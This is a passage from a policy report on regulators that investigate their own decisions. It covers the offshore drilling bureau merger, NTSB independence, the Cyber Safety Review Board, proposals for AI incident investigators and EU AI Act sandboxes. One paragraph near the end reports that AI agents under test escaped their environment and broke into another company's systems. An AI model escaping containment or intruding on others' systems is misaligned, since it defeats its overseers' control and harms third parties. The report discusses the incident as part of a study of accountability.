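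A presidential commission had criticised the government much more harshly in January 2011. According to *New Bureau Will Oversee Both Offshore Drilling and Seabed Mining*, federal investigations, including the commission's, found that MMS had become too close to the industry and that its structure favoured energy development over safety. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Regulatory Blowout* (2010) also blamed the regulator, along with BP, and called the disaster "entirely preventable".

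The difference is roughly what a conflict of interest would produce. But unlike most of the authorities in the robotaxi cases, the successor agency addressed its own rules. By then it had a new head, and the president and many others had condemned MMS, so it had little left to protect. The two inquiries also had different tasks. The joint panel mostly examined what happened on the rig, while the president had asked the commission to examine policy as well.

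### The offshore merger of 2026

The separate safety bureau did not obviously do better than MMS. In 2016 the GAO found that the bureau had made little progress on long-standing weaknesses in how it investigated accidents and enforced its rules. The presidential commission had wanted a safety agency whose director served a fixed term, to protect it from political pressure, but Congress never created one. Both new bureaus still answered to the interior secretary.

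In July 2026 Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed an order that merged the leasing and safety bureaus into the Marine Minerals Administration, as Stevenson (2026) reported in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*. Revenue collection stayed separate. Burgum recombined the two missions that, according to Carrigan, really could interfere with each other.

The department told the Journal of Petroleum Technology that the merger would improve coordination while keeping every safety standard. Jim Noe, an energy lawyer quoted by Holland & Knight (2026), said officials had discussed the idea ever since the split and that oil companies were not behind it. Coordination was also the reason for creating MMS in 1982, so the argument is not just a pretext. Senior Democrats were unconvinced and asked the GAO to investigate whether the merger would weaken oversight (Office of Rep. Jared Huffman,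 *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*, 2026).

Two events in the new bureau's first months seemed to support the critics. In August it proposed looser rules for exploratory drilling in the Arctic, which the Department of the Interior presented as part of the president's commitment to "American Energy Dominance". But this was the second time a Trump administration had tried to roll back the Arctic rules (Anchondo, 2026, *Interior moves to ease Obama-era Arctic drilling requirements*), so the policy is older than the merger. Later that month the bureau's acting director, Matt Giacona, announced he was leaving for Halliburton, the oil services company that had cemented the Deepwater Horizon's well (Patteson, 2026, *Trump’s head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton*). However, officials also left for the industry when the bureaus were separate.

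Any measure of the merger's effect will have to account for staff cuts. The two bureaus employed about 1,500 people under President Biden and about 1,000 in 2026, and the administration has proposed cutting that to 874, according to E&E News' *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge*. If inspections decline, the cuts could explain the decline as easily as the new structure could.

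### A comparison of 144 agencies

Disasters are a poor guide to how agencies usually perform, because people remember the regulators that failed and forget the combined agencies that worked well. Carrigan therefore also compared 144 federal agencies. His data came from a Bush administration scheme in which White House budget examiners, working with the agencies, rated almost every government programme between 2002 and 2008. Each rating included a score for results from 0 to 100, and he averaged these scores across each agency's programmes, weighted by funding. He counted an agency as a mixed regulator if it ran both regulatory and non-regulatory programmes.

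| Type of agency | Number | Average score for results |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators with no other major function | 11 | 63.3 |
| Agencies that do not regulate | 95 | 56.2 |
| Mixed regulators | 38 | 47.9 |

After he adjusted for each agency's funding and political leaning, mixed regulators scored about 9.5 points lower than the others, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 17 points. The gap was almost the same when he compared agencies within the same department. The most relevant comparison, between mixed and single-purpose regulators, showed a difference of 15 points, but only 11 agencies had regulation as their sole function, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 30.

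The evidence so far supports splitting, but mixed regulators scored 49.0 on their regulatory programmes and 48.2 on the rest. This looks more like general confusion than a conflict of interest, because regulators that neglected regulation for promotion or other work should have scored lower on their regulatory programmes.

Carrigan tested the confusion theory with a survey of federal staff. About 29% of employees at mixed regulators strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, compared with about 32% at the other agencies. This difference explained part of the gap in performance but left much of it unexplained. He suggests that governments often combine tasks because the tasks depend on each other, and that such tasks are hard to do well under any structure. An agency can separate its goals internally, as MMS did with revenue and safety, but the separation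 makes coordination harder. In a later article, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), he found that agencies with more programmes perform worse, so part of the poor performance may come from having too much to do.

The ratings have weaknesses too. A review for the Cato Institute praised the study but noted that the executive branch was rating its own programmes. Politics also affected the scores. Moving from the political leaning of the Labor Department to that of the more conservative Interior Department was associated with a gain of about 11 points, more than the penalty for being a mixed regulator. Carrigan adjusted for political leaning where he could.

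A more basic problem is that the scores measured whether agencies met their goals, which an agency can do every year before a major accident such as a rig explosion. Many of the agencies' other functions, such as research or handing out grants, also had nothing to do with promoting an industry. The study is good evidence that mixed regulators tend to perform worse, but it provides little evidence about whether they investigate their own permitting decisions fairly.

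Despite that lower performance, regulators with several missions can share information and avoid duplicating work, Carrigan and Poole (2015) observe. When Congress considered taking bank supervision away from the Federal Reserve after the 2008 financial crisis, the Fed's chairman, Ben Bernanke, argued that supervising banks gave the Fed knowledge it needed to manage a crisis. Opponents worried that the Fed might set interest rates to protect the banks it supervised and so hide its own mistakes. Congress left supervision with the Fed, added a vice chair to oversee it and moved consumer protection to a new bureau.

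### Why the histories cannot isolate the effect of a split

Disasters are rare, so a quiet period after a reform proves little. The last American offshore blowout to cause a comparable national outcry before 2010 was off Santa Barbara in 1969. If one such disaster happens every 41 years on average, the chance of getting through the safety bureau's 15 years of separate existence without one is

P(no disaster) = e^(−15 / 41) ≈ 69%.

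That is the chance if the split made no difference. If it halved the risk, the chance would be about 83%. Someone who initially thought these two possibilities equally likely should, after 15 quiet years, put the chance that the split worked at only about 55%. Three Mile Island is likewise weak evidence against the nuclear split, because nobody knows how many accidents would have happened if the AEC had not been split.

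Governments also tend to split agencies just after something has gone badly wrong, when companies are frightened and legislators are willing to pay for inspectors and stricter rules. Safety would probably improve for a while even without a split. After Fukushima, Japan changed its regulator, its standards and the number of reactors it ran within a few years. Splitting can also look less effective than it could be when a government does it mainly for show and gives the new regulator no money.

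Intermediate outcomes, such as violations found, are more frequent than disasters but harder to interpret. If a new regulator finds more violations, it may be looking harder, or the industry may be committing more of them. Comparisons between split and unsplit agencies are also hard to interpret, because drugs, rockets and reactors fail in different ways and Congress did not choose at random which agencies to split.

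| Regulator | Change in structure | Who usually investigates failures |
|---|---|---|
| US nuclear | Promotion removed in 1974 | NRC, or the Energy Department for its own reactors |
| Japanese nuclear | Moved out of the industry ministry in 2012 | NRA, though parliament's commission investigated Fukushima |
| FAA, aircraft | Promotional duty cut back in 1996 | NTSB |
| FAA, space launches | None | The operator, under FAA supervision |
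| FDA | None, but more powers from 2007 | FDA |
| US offshore drilling | Split in 2010–11, leasing and safety merged in 2026 | The safety regulator, sometimes with the Coast Guard |

The reforms also provide little evidence about self-review, because hardly any of them changed who investigates. After 1974 the NRC still investigated accidents at reactors it had licensed, and the offshore safety bureau both issued drilling permits and investigated accidents on the wells. Among these regulators, only the aircraft side of the FAA routinely has an outside body investigate failures of what it approved, and that body's reports often discuss the FAA itself.

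## What independent accident investigators have found about regulators

When an airliner crashes in the United States, the NTSB investigates, so the FAA does not decide whether it was wrong to approve the plane. The NTSB neither certifies aircraft nor promotes aviation. Many other countries have a similar body. Moving investigations out of the regulator addresses the problem of self-review, which most of the agency splits did not address.

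### How the NTSB left the Transportation Department

At first, American aviation officials investigated themselves. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 required the Commerce Department both to encourage aviation and to find out why planes crashed. In May 1935, an airliner crashed in Missouri, killing Senator Bronson Cutting. The department ran the radio beacons that pilots navigated by, but its investigators blamed the airline, TWA. A Senate committee also investigated and blamed the department, partly because of faulty beacons. The senators were not neutral, since they had lost a colleague, but they examined the department's own role in the crash, which the department had a reason to play down.

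Air accident investigation passed to the Civil Aeronautics Board in 1940 and to the new NTSB in 1967, according to NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board*. The Senate Government Operations Committee (1966) had proposed an independent, bipartisan board inside the new Transportation Department, which also contained the FAA. Congress thought a large department could handle the small board's payroll and offices more cheaply.

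The Senate Committee on Commerce's *Transportation Safety Act of 1974* (1974) describes the trouble the arrangement soon caused. In October 1970 the head of the FAA and his deputy asked the board to let the FAA rewrite accident reports before publication. They disliked an unpublished report that gave the FAA some responsibility for a 1969 midair collision that killed more than 80 people. The board refused. White House aides then pressed the board's chairman to dismiss its executive director, and a political appointee with no background in air safety took over most of the director's job. The appointee repeatedly told the staff that the board was not independent.

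In March 1973 a department official warned that the board's Republican members would be "disciplined" over the contents of its next annual report. In an earlier annual report, a majority of the members had written that the board's place in the department raised doubts about its objectivity.

The members' letters to the committee complicate this account. The chairman, John Reed, wrote that the official had later told him to ignore the threat. Another member, William Haley, remembered hearing that the board should avoid criticising the FAA in public. But several members insisted that nobody had tried to influence an accident finding, so the letters are better evidence of pressure on the board than of altered reports. The committee thought the appearance of the board's independence mattered as much as the reality.

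Congress gave its reason in the Independent Safety Board Act of 1974, part of U.S. Congress' *Public Law 93-633* (1975). The board had to reach conclusions that might be critical of other agencies, and no agency could do that properly unless it was "totally separate and independent" from the rest. The board left the department on 1 April 1975 with several protections:

- No more than three of its five members could belong to one party. They served five-year terms, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.
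- The board could send its budget requests and testimony to Congress without another agency's approval.
- It could ask the transportation secretary to investigate some accidents on its behalf, but not if someone alleged that the federal government was at fault.

### The international rules

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, sets the worldwide standards for investigating air accidents. The country where a plane crashes normally leads the investigation, and the countries that designed, built, registered and operated the plane may send representatives. The investigation's only purpose is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame or liability. Since 2016 the annex has required every country to have an investigation authority independent of its aviation regulators. Practice varies because countries may depart from the standards if they notify the others.

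EU Regulation 996/2010 makes similar principles binding on member states. Each must have a permanent investigation authority that is "functionally independent" of the bodies that certify aircraft, license crews or run air traffic control, and of anyone else whose interests could conflict with its task. Regulators with no conflict of interest may advise the investigators.

Functional independence is a weaker condition than the one Congress set in 1974. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, which worked under the EU regulation for a decade, is part of the Department for Transport yet is well respected, so Congress probably went too far in saying that only a totally separate agency could do the job. But Britain's aviation regulator is a separate corporation outside the department, so the investigators and the regulator are less closely tied under a common chief than the NTSB and the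 FAA once were.

### How an inquiry works

NTSB investigators can enter an accident site, inspect records and demand testimony, and a court can enforce their demands. They invite organisations with useful knowledge, such as the manufacturer, the airline and the pilots' union, to join the investigation as parties. Parties supply experts and may propose findings, but they can't send lawyers or insurers. The FAA also takes part in aviation inquiries, but federal law bars it from helping to determine probable cause.

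The 1974 Act bars anyone suing for damages from using the board's reports as evidence, but the board often publishes its interviews in major American cases. European witnesses get stronger protection, because investigators there generally can't release witness statements for purposes other than the investigation unless a national authority decides that the benefit outweighs the harm to future investigations.

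Staff at the U.S. National Transportation Safety Board draft a report, and the board's members vote on it in public. The U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* lets members discuss a case in private only if they take no vote and the discussion includes the board's general counsel and at least one member from each political party represented on the board. They must normally publish a summary within two business days. These rules make it harder for a chair to soften a finding quietly. Members can also list several causes, so they can fault both a pilot and a regulator.

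Finally, the board makes recommendations, which nobody has to follow. An agency that receives one must reply within 90 days, according to PolicyRisk, a website that tracks policy, but it may refuse. By August 2024 the NTSB had issued more than 15,500 recommendations and closed over 12,700 of them, and recipients had carried out 82% of the closed ones. Those figures imply that recipients had carried out about two-thirds of everything the board had ever recommended:

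0.82 × 12,700 / 15,500 ≈ 67%.

The board's record is impressive for a body with no power to compel anyone. However, the board itself decides when a response is good enough to count. It also counts a recommendation adopted after 15 years the same as one adopted in a month, and an easy change to a manual the same as an expensive new rule.

### The collision near Reagan airport

On the night of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided over the Potomac River near Washington's Reagan airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The helicopter was flying along Route 4, a path the FAA had drawn past the airport. The FAA also ran the control tower, so an FAA inquiry would have had to judge its own route design and its own controllers.

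In *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, the NTSB named the FAA first in its statement of probable cause. The board found that the FAA had placed a helicopter route too close to a runway approach, failed to review the route regularly, and failed to act on recommendations to reduce the risk. It also blamed the helicopter crew, the overloaded tower team and the Army.

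NTSB chair Homendy (2026) told Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that a helicopter flying over the riverbank at the route's maximum height had only about 75 feet of vertical separation from a plane descending to runway 33. The FAA's rules called for annual reviews of such routes, but the agency could not produce a record of any for the Washington area. Between January 2018 and February 2025, helicopters on two routes near the airport came within 500 feet of planes 348 times.

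Some people had recognised these warnings before the accident. After a near collision in the same area in 2013, a group of tower controllers proposed moving or removing the stretch of Route 4 beside the airport. They repeated the proposal in later years, and members recalled getting no explanation of why their managers had not adopted it. The group also asked the FAA to mark danger spots on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused, partly because it used the word "hotspots" only for places on the ground.

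The FAA reacted quickly to the collision. It restricted the airspace at once, and it removed part of the route three days after the NTSB issued an urgent recommendation in March 2025. It was less thorough in examining its past decisions. It reviewed helicopter routes around the country but left out Reagan airport, possibly because the route there had already changed. In January 2026 it told the NTSB that it had studied the airport in depth, but it had not handed over the study when the NTSB finished its report. A regulator worried about its reputation might well fix a dangerous permission without explaining why it granted it.

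The NTSB's final report on the DCA mid-air collision is nearly 400 pages long, according to AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report*. The Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation* reports that the NTSB's members presented 74 findings and 50 recommendations, and that 33 of the recommendations were for the FAA.

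### The 737 MAX inquiries

The first of the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes happened off Indonesia, so Indonesia's investigators led the inquiry. In October 2019 they reported that an automatic system called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. They also examined the plane's approval and found that Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond had followed industry guidelines but were wrong, and that its reliance on one sensor had met the certification requirements.

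An enforcement investigation would probably have stopped there, because Boeing had complied on both points. The Indonesian investigators instead questioned the requirements themselves. The NTSB, which assisted them, drew a similar conclusion in September 2019 and made seven recommendations to the FAA, mainly about how the agency should test assumptions about pilots when it certifies aircraft.

The FAA had meanwhile asked an outside panel, led by a former NTSB chairman, to review its certification of the plane. The panel included representatives of nine foreign regulators. It found that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to judge Boeing's work on it independently. So a regulator can commission a review that harshly criticizes it, but the FAA did so after most of the world had grounded the plane, when a favorable report would have had little credibility.

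The inquiry into the second crash, in Ethiopia, ended in a dispute. The investigators belonged to Ethiopia's transport ministry, and the state owned the airline. In December 2022 they attributed the crash to MCAS. The NTSB agreed that MCAS was a cause but objected that the investigators had said too little about the crew's performance. It also believed a bird had probably broken the sensor, while the Ethiopians blamed an electrical fault from the factory.

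The NTSB may have been biased, because it represented the country that had built and certified the plane. But air-accident investigators from France, home of Boeing's main rival, Airbus, made much the same criticism about the crew. Their agreement makes it harder to dismiss the NTSB's objection as national loyalty. It also suggests that an investigation office can be independent of the aviation regulator and still have reasons to protect a state-owned airline.

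The NTSB's reports on Reagan airport and on Arizona's part in the Tempe crash show that independent investigators can find fault with regulators, but not how often they do. The board has investigated more than 153,000 aviation accidents, and these two cases are among its most famous.

### Experts, time and money

Independent investigators rely on people they may have to criticise. Boeing knows more about a Boeing plane than anyone at the NTSB, and it may face lawsuits over a crash. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorization of the National Transportation Safety Board* (2006) discusses lobbying of the board's officials and the use of impartial outside experts on investigating teams. The NTSB also relies on information from the FAA, which it may have to criticise. Homendy reported that, in the Reagan inquiry, the FAA repeatedly failed to supply information it had agreed to provide.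 Some FAA employees feared retaliation, and one safety specialist would not speak to investigators until her retirement was final.

Investigations are also slow. Wood (2026) points out in *NTSB Final Report* that Annex 13 recommends a final report within twelve months where possible. The NTSB took slightly longer than that to report on the Reagan airport collision and 20 months to report on Tempe. It can issue urgent recommendations sooner, and did so 41 days after the Reagan collision. A company can change an AI system many times in a year, so investigators might have to publish interim findings routinely and require the company to keep a copy of the version that failed.

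The board spent about $131 million in 2024 and $148 million in 2025, according to OpenTheBooks' *National Transportation Safety Board*. The FAA's budget is more than 100 times as large, though it also covers air traffic control.

Even a good investigation achieves little if the regulator does not act on its findings. After two sightseeing planes collided in Alaska in 2019, the NTSB asked the FAA in 2021 to require equipment that shows pilots the positions of nearby aircraft, at least for tour operators in busy areas. The FAA replied in November 2024 that its current requirements were adequate. The midair collision near Reagan National Airport happened about two months later. The 2021 request would not have covered the airliner in that collision, but the NTSB had also recommended the technology more widely. In the NTSB's simulation, the equipment would have first alerted the airliner's crew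 59 seconds before impact, about 40 seconds earlier than the system they had.

The FAA's refusals to adopt NTSB recommendations are sometimes reasonable. The FAA has to weigh the cost of a new rule, while the NTSB can recommend anything that would improve safety and leave others to pay for it. An investigator with the power to enforce its recommendations would also have to consider costs, and would have its own regulatory decisions to defend.

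### Who can dismiss the investigators

NTSB members have largely lost their protection against dismissal. On 5 May 2025 the White House dismissed the board's vice chair, Alvin Brown, in a short email that gave no reason, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Brown v. Trump*. CBS News' *Trump White House fires Biden-appointed vice chair of NTSB* reported that Brown, a Democrat, had joined the board a year earlier, on the same day as Todd Inman, a Republican.

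Inman, who had been a public face of the Reagan investigation (TribLive, 2026), lost his seat in March 2026, about five weeks after the board voted on the report. A few days later the White House gave its reasons, accusing him of drinking on the job, harassing staff, misusing government resources and missing at least half of the board's meetings (Fortune, 2026). He denied the allegations. The timing alone is weak evidence that Inman lost his job because of the report, particularly as Homendy, who had presented its criticisms to Congress, stayed on as chair.

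Trump's firing of a National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) member left the board with three members, the minimum for a quorum, so one more departure would have stopped it from adopting reports. Funk (2026) reported in *Trump fires NTSB member who calls it a ‘political hit job’* that the board had more than 1,000 open investigations.

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices business practices. The justices voted six to three to overturn a 91-year-old precedent that had let Congress protect the heads of independent agencies from dismissal (Michigan Public, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the president must be able to control the FTC because it "unquestionably exercises executive power" (quoted in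 Gibson Dunn, *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*, 2026).

It was unclear whether the ruling would cover the NTSB. In *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, the Congressional Research Service expected it to cover commissions with powers such as suing in federal court, issuing binding rules and judging claims. The NTSB issues no safety rules for the industry, but it hears appeals from pilots who lose their licences. On 31 October a federal judge, Dabney Friedrich, held that the NTSB's members wield executive power, and dismissed Brown's lawsuit.

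If that decision stands, the president can now dismiss the board's members at will, so the board is independent of the FAA but not of the president. This matters little when the FAA has made a mistake that the White House doesn't care about, but more for exempted robotaxis, because the president's own transportation secretary ordered NHTSA to let Zoox deploy them. Congress might avoid the problem by putting an investigator in the legislative branch, where the GAO is. That investigator could make recommendations, but the Constitution would probably bar it from ordering companies to act.

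### The Cyber Safety Review Board

In May 2021, President Biden ordered the Department of Homeland Security to create the Cyber Safety Review Board, and the department set it up the following February. People often compared it to the NTSB, but its members were government officials and technology executives who served part-time. Congress had not established it by statute, and it could not compel anyone to give evidence.

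In April 2024, the US Cyber Safety Review Board reported that a Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's email service had been preventable and that the company's security culture was inadequate. But one of the board's leaders worked for Google, a competitor of Microsoft. Members were supposed to step aside when they had a conflict of interest, which is harder to arrange when the field has only a few large companies and the board needs their expertise.

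The board was less useful for examining the government. Biden's order told it to begin with the SolarWinds attack, in which hackers had entered several federal agencies, including Homeland Security. The board instead reviewed a flaw in open-source software and never published a report on SolarWinds. Officials said others had already studied the attack thoroughly. That may be true, but the decision also meant that the board, which was part of Homeland Security, didn't have to judge its own department.

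In January 2025, just after President Trump took office, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board while the board was investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies. Because no statute protected the board, the department could end the board's work without asking Congress. The Independent Safety Board Act of 1974 still prevents anyone from abolishing the NTSB this way.

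### Five ways to separate the investigator

Governments can choose among several degrees of separation. The table lists them from weakest to strongest.

| Option | What it achieves | What can still go wrong | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recusal | Removes an individual with a personal tie | Colleagues answer to the same head | Little money, but the loss of someone who may know the subject best |
| Walled-off internal team | Keeps the people who issued the permit out of the inquiry | The head controls the team's budget and its reports | Some duplicated staff, and slower sharing of information |
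| Second agency | Puts a different head in charge | It may share the first agency's goals or defer to its expertise | Two sets of specialists, and disputes over who leads |
| Permanent independent investigator | Provides experience, legal powers and a habit of publishing | It needs evidence from the regulator and can't enforce its advice | A full budget even in quiet years |
| One-off public inquiry | Can examine ministers and laws as well as the regulator | The government usually decides whether to hold it and who leads it | High cost for each case, a slow start, and nobody left to follow up |

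In 2004 the FAA created a separate internal office to oversee the safety of its own air traffic control division. The office had existed for two decades when the helicopter route contributed to 67 deaths. It may have prevented other accidents, though those are harder to count. In nuclear power, Congress asked the NRC for a study of whether an independent organisation should investigate serious events. The study compared practice in nuclear power and aviation and considered several designs, including a separate Office of Nuclear Safety, but the NRC still investigates the reactors it licenses.

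The ranking is approximate. Britain's investigators belong to a government department but probably have more freedom in practice than an American board whose members the president can dismiss. A public inquiry, such as Japan's parliamentary commission on Fukushima, has the broadest scope, but a government is unlikely to convene one when a delivery robot breaks someone's hip. For frequent, smaller failures, a permanent investigator is the strongest realistic option, provided the country has enough such failures to keep specialists busy.

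### Proposals for an AI accident investigator

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board, modelled partly on the NTSB. Winfield and colleagues want robots to carry a recorder, like an aircraft's, so that investigators don't depend on the manufacturer's goodwill. They also note that airlines and hospitals investigate most minor incidents themselves. The English health service receives over two million incident reports a year, of which about 50,000 involve moderate to severe harm. If AI failures become that common, a national body could examine only a tiny share of them and would need clear rules for choosing which, such as whether someone died or the type of failure is new.

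*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a detailed incident regime for the most capable AI models.

1. Before releasing a model, the company writes a "national security case", a structured argument that the model doesn't pose an unacceptable threat. One claim might be that it can't help a skilled programmer with no security training find and exploit software flaws.
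2. Any event that weakens a claim in the case counts as an incident, even if nobody has suffered harm. The company must report it within 24 hours of discovering it.
3. A government agency coordinates emergency containment if necessary, then investigates the cause with extensive access to the model.
4. The agency can require every relevant company to make the improvements it identifies.

The plan's definition of an incident is the part that best addresses concerns about self-review. Investigators would start from the argument that justified the release, so they could hardly avoid asking whether it was sound. A government that approved the model would have relied on the same argument.

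Ortega gives a single agency two jobs that American aviation divides between the NTSB and the FAA. Combining them would make recommendations binding and avoid the delays that followed the NTSB's advice on cockpit equipment. It would also bring back self-review, because if the agency ordered a fix and a similar failure followed, it would have to investigate whether its own fix had been inadequate. One solution would be to let the agency handle containment and orders while a separate body investigated any repeat failure.

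Another objection is that AI may not suit this kind of investigation, because nobody can yet reliably explain why a large AI model produced a particular output, as Ortega acknowledges, whereas air-crash investigators can often find a broken part. But investigators can rerun a saved model thousands of times under slightly different conditions, which is impossible with a crashed plane. They also wouldn't need to understand every calculation inside the model to establish what tests the company ran, what the regulator asked for and who ignored a warning. The NTSB reached its conclusions about Route 4 mostly from that kind of evidence.

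Expertise would be harder to secure because few people understand the newest models, and most of those people work for the companies that build them. An AI investigator would therefore rely on the parties to an investigation at least as heavily as the NTSB does. Companies would also resist handing over trade secrets that might leak or end up in a lawsuit. A statute could protect confidential material, as aviation law does, but a body that can't compel disclosure, like the Cyber Safety Review Board, would have to accept whatever a company chose to share.

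For now, companies and private researchers investigate AI failures. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI and two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, wrote the post-mortems (Perez, 2026, *The Law of Stop*). All three appeared on 26 August, about five weeks after OpenAI disclosed the incident, much faster than a typical NTSB report. But private groups can't subpoena a company's records or compel a government agency to explain what it knew.

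## Who would investigate under present AI and automated-vehicle law

Several laws passed since 2018 give public bodies the power to investigate AI systems or automated vehicles. These laws are also evidence of which conflicts of interest legislators had noticed, because a legislature rarely forbids one body from holding two roles unless someone has complained about the combination.

### The EU's duty to be impartial

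The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. Most of the Act's duties fall on companies that supply high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides which emergency patients a doctor sees first. Each member state must name a market surveillance authority, which checks products already on sale and can order a company to correct or withdraw them. Each state must also name a notifying authority, which approves and monitors the private firms that assess some systems before sale.

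*Article 70*, in the current text published by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, requires these authorities to act "independently, impartially and without bias". However, one body may do both jobs and may also advise companies on how to comply. *Recital 154*, the official explanation of the rule, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, repeats the duty without specifying any conflict it should prevent.

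Under the EU's AI Act, private firms that assess AI systems must not sell advice to the companies they assess. When police forces or border agencies use certain AI systems, a data protection authority or a similarly independent body must oversee them, under Article 74 in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. Legislators evidently considered the conflicts of interest that arise when firms assess their own clients and governments oversee their own police. But a public authority that advises a company and later investigates it has only the general duty to be impartial.

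### What a sandbox is for

A regulatory sandbox is a scheme in which an authority relaxes rules for a supervised trial of a new product. Article 57 requires every member state to have at least one for AI, alone or with other countries. The company and the authority agree on a plan, which can include a trial on real patients or customers. FARI, an AI research institute in Brussels, notes that the act does not expressly allow exemptions from its requirements, but gives participants some flexibility by limiting penalties. It also suggests that market surveillance authorities might be well suited to running sandboxes, because advising companies on the rules fits with monitoring compliance.

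The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) describes how sandboxes help regulators write better policies, help companies build products that comply, and give consumers safer products. But sandboxes also have a promotional mandate. Their legal aims include innovation, competitiveness and faster market access, and authorities must use their discretion "with the objective of supporting innovation in AI in the Union".

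Authorities also need companies to volunteer for sandboxes. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025), an academic article, lists capacity, coordination and attractiveness to companies as the three main challenges. An authority with few applicants has some reason to avoid a reputation for harsh investigations, much like the invented city's development office.

### A patient harmed in a trial

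Suppose a start-up has software that ranks emergency patients by urgency, and tests it in a hospital through a regulatory sandbox. One authority handles all the country's tasks under the AI Act. The software ranks a woman with a serious blood infection as a minor case. She waits five hours and loses a leg.

1. **Advice.** Before the trial, the start-up asked whether a nurse had to check every ranking. The authority advised that checking the most urgent groups was enough.
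2. **Report.** The start-up must report the injury to the market surveillance authority within 15 days of learning of it, or within ten if the patient dies. This is the body that gave the advice.
3. **First investigation.** The start-up investigates its own software. It must tell the authority before altering the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes.
4. **Official response.** The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days. It can suspend the trial if nothing else would make it safe.
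5. **Penalty.** If the start-up followed the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, the authority may not fine it for breaking the AI Act.
6. **Publication.** At the end, the authority writes a report on the trial. The public can read it only if both the start-up and the authority agree.

The reporting steps come from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, and the rest from Article 57. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 76* has authorities check that a sandbox trial on real people meets the legal conditions "as part of their supervisory role". Legislators do not seem to have worried about the overlap between supervising a trial and checking it.

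In this example the authority's advice was probably the worst mistake, since a nurse would have had a good chance of noticing how ill the woman was. It is fair not to fine a company for doing what its regulator told it to do. The protection also gives the start-up a reason to bring up the advice, and the companies in the robotaxi cases mostly had no such reason. But the start-up only has to convince the authority that it acted in good faith. The authority can then close the case without a fine and never discuss whether its guidance was sound. Both would avoid embarrassment, and either could keep the trial report private.

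The woman could still sue, because the company remains liable for the harm. Its lawyers might well produce the advice in court. The authority must also publish an annual report on its sandbox, or extracts from that report, covering incidents and lessons learnt, but it writes the report itself. Legislators could reduce the problem with a simple rule that every incident report from a sandbox must include the guidance the company had received.

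The start-up might also benefit later, because other authorities and private assessors must take its trial report "positively into account" when they assess the finished product for sale. A mistake in the sandbox could therefore carry over into that assessment.

### When the software is a medical device

Much hospital software is legally a medical device, so a different authority may receive the report. Companies report injuries involving medical devices under medical-device law, and use the AI Act's reporting system only for breaches of fundamental rights, such as discrimination. In Spain, an injury report would go to the medicines agency, under the health ministry, rather than to the AI agency. Legislators did this to avoid duplicate reports, but it also happens to separate the investigator from the adviser.

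That separation may not last through a sandbox trial, because the authority running the sandbox must involve other regulators whose laws apply. If the medicines agency had helped supervise the trial and given guidance, it too would be unable to fine the start-up for following that guidance, and would have its own advice to defend.

Companies can also test high-risk systems on the public outside a sandbox if the market surveillance authority approves a test plan. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law requires explicit approval. A review after an accident might therefore find that nobody at the authority had read the plan.

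### Most of these rules do not apply yet

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed much of the act. Countries now have until 2 August 2027 to open their sandboxes, a year longer than before. The main duties for high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as ranking emergency patients, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

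The duty to report serious incidents was not postponed. It formally applied from August 2026, but it can have little practical effect until the rules that define a high-risk system apply. Systems already on sale by then stay outside the AI Act unless their makers significantly change the design, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. An older system could therefore injure a patient in a private hospital in 2029 without anyone having to report the injury under the act.

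The Commission has drafted guidance on these reports. *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), a summary by the law firm Freshfields, lists the purposes as early warning, accountability for companies and to some degree users, quick corrections, and transparency. It does not list accountability for an authority that approved a trial.

### The authorities Spain and Germany chose

Spain set up a new agency, AESIA, under its ministry for digital transformation, which also promotes the country's digital economy. Spain opened a sandbox well before the deadline and admitted 12 high-risk systems, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service. AESIA has also published guidelines for companies.

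Germany's government chose the Bundesnetzagentur, which already regulates telecommunications, energy and railways and is in the economics ministry's portfolio. Its page *AI regulatory sandboxes* describes a pilot project that simulated a sandbox, and calls sandboxes a tool that "fosters innovation". The law requires both agencies to be impartial, and neither is a development office, but each belongs to a ministry that would like AI companies to succeed.

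The practical argument for a single authority is that experts are scarce. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt argue in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that overseeing AI systems that act on their own takes deep technical knowledge and costly investment, which governments struggle to provide. A small country that split its AI authority in two might end up with two weak ones. It could instead ask another member state's authority to investigate failures in its sandbox. All 27 member states apply the same act, so the investigators would already know the rules, though they might not know the language or the hospital.

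### Cars and the diesel scandal

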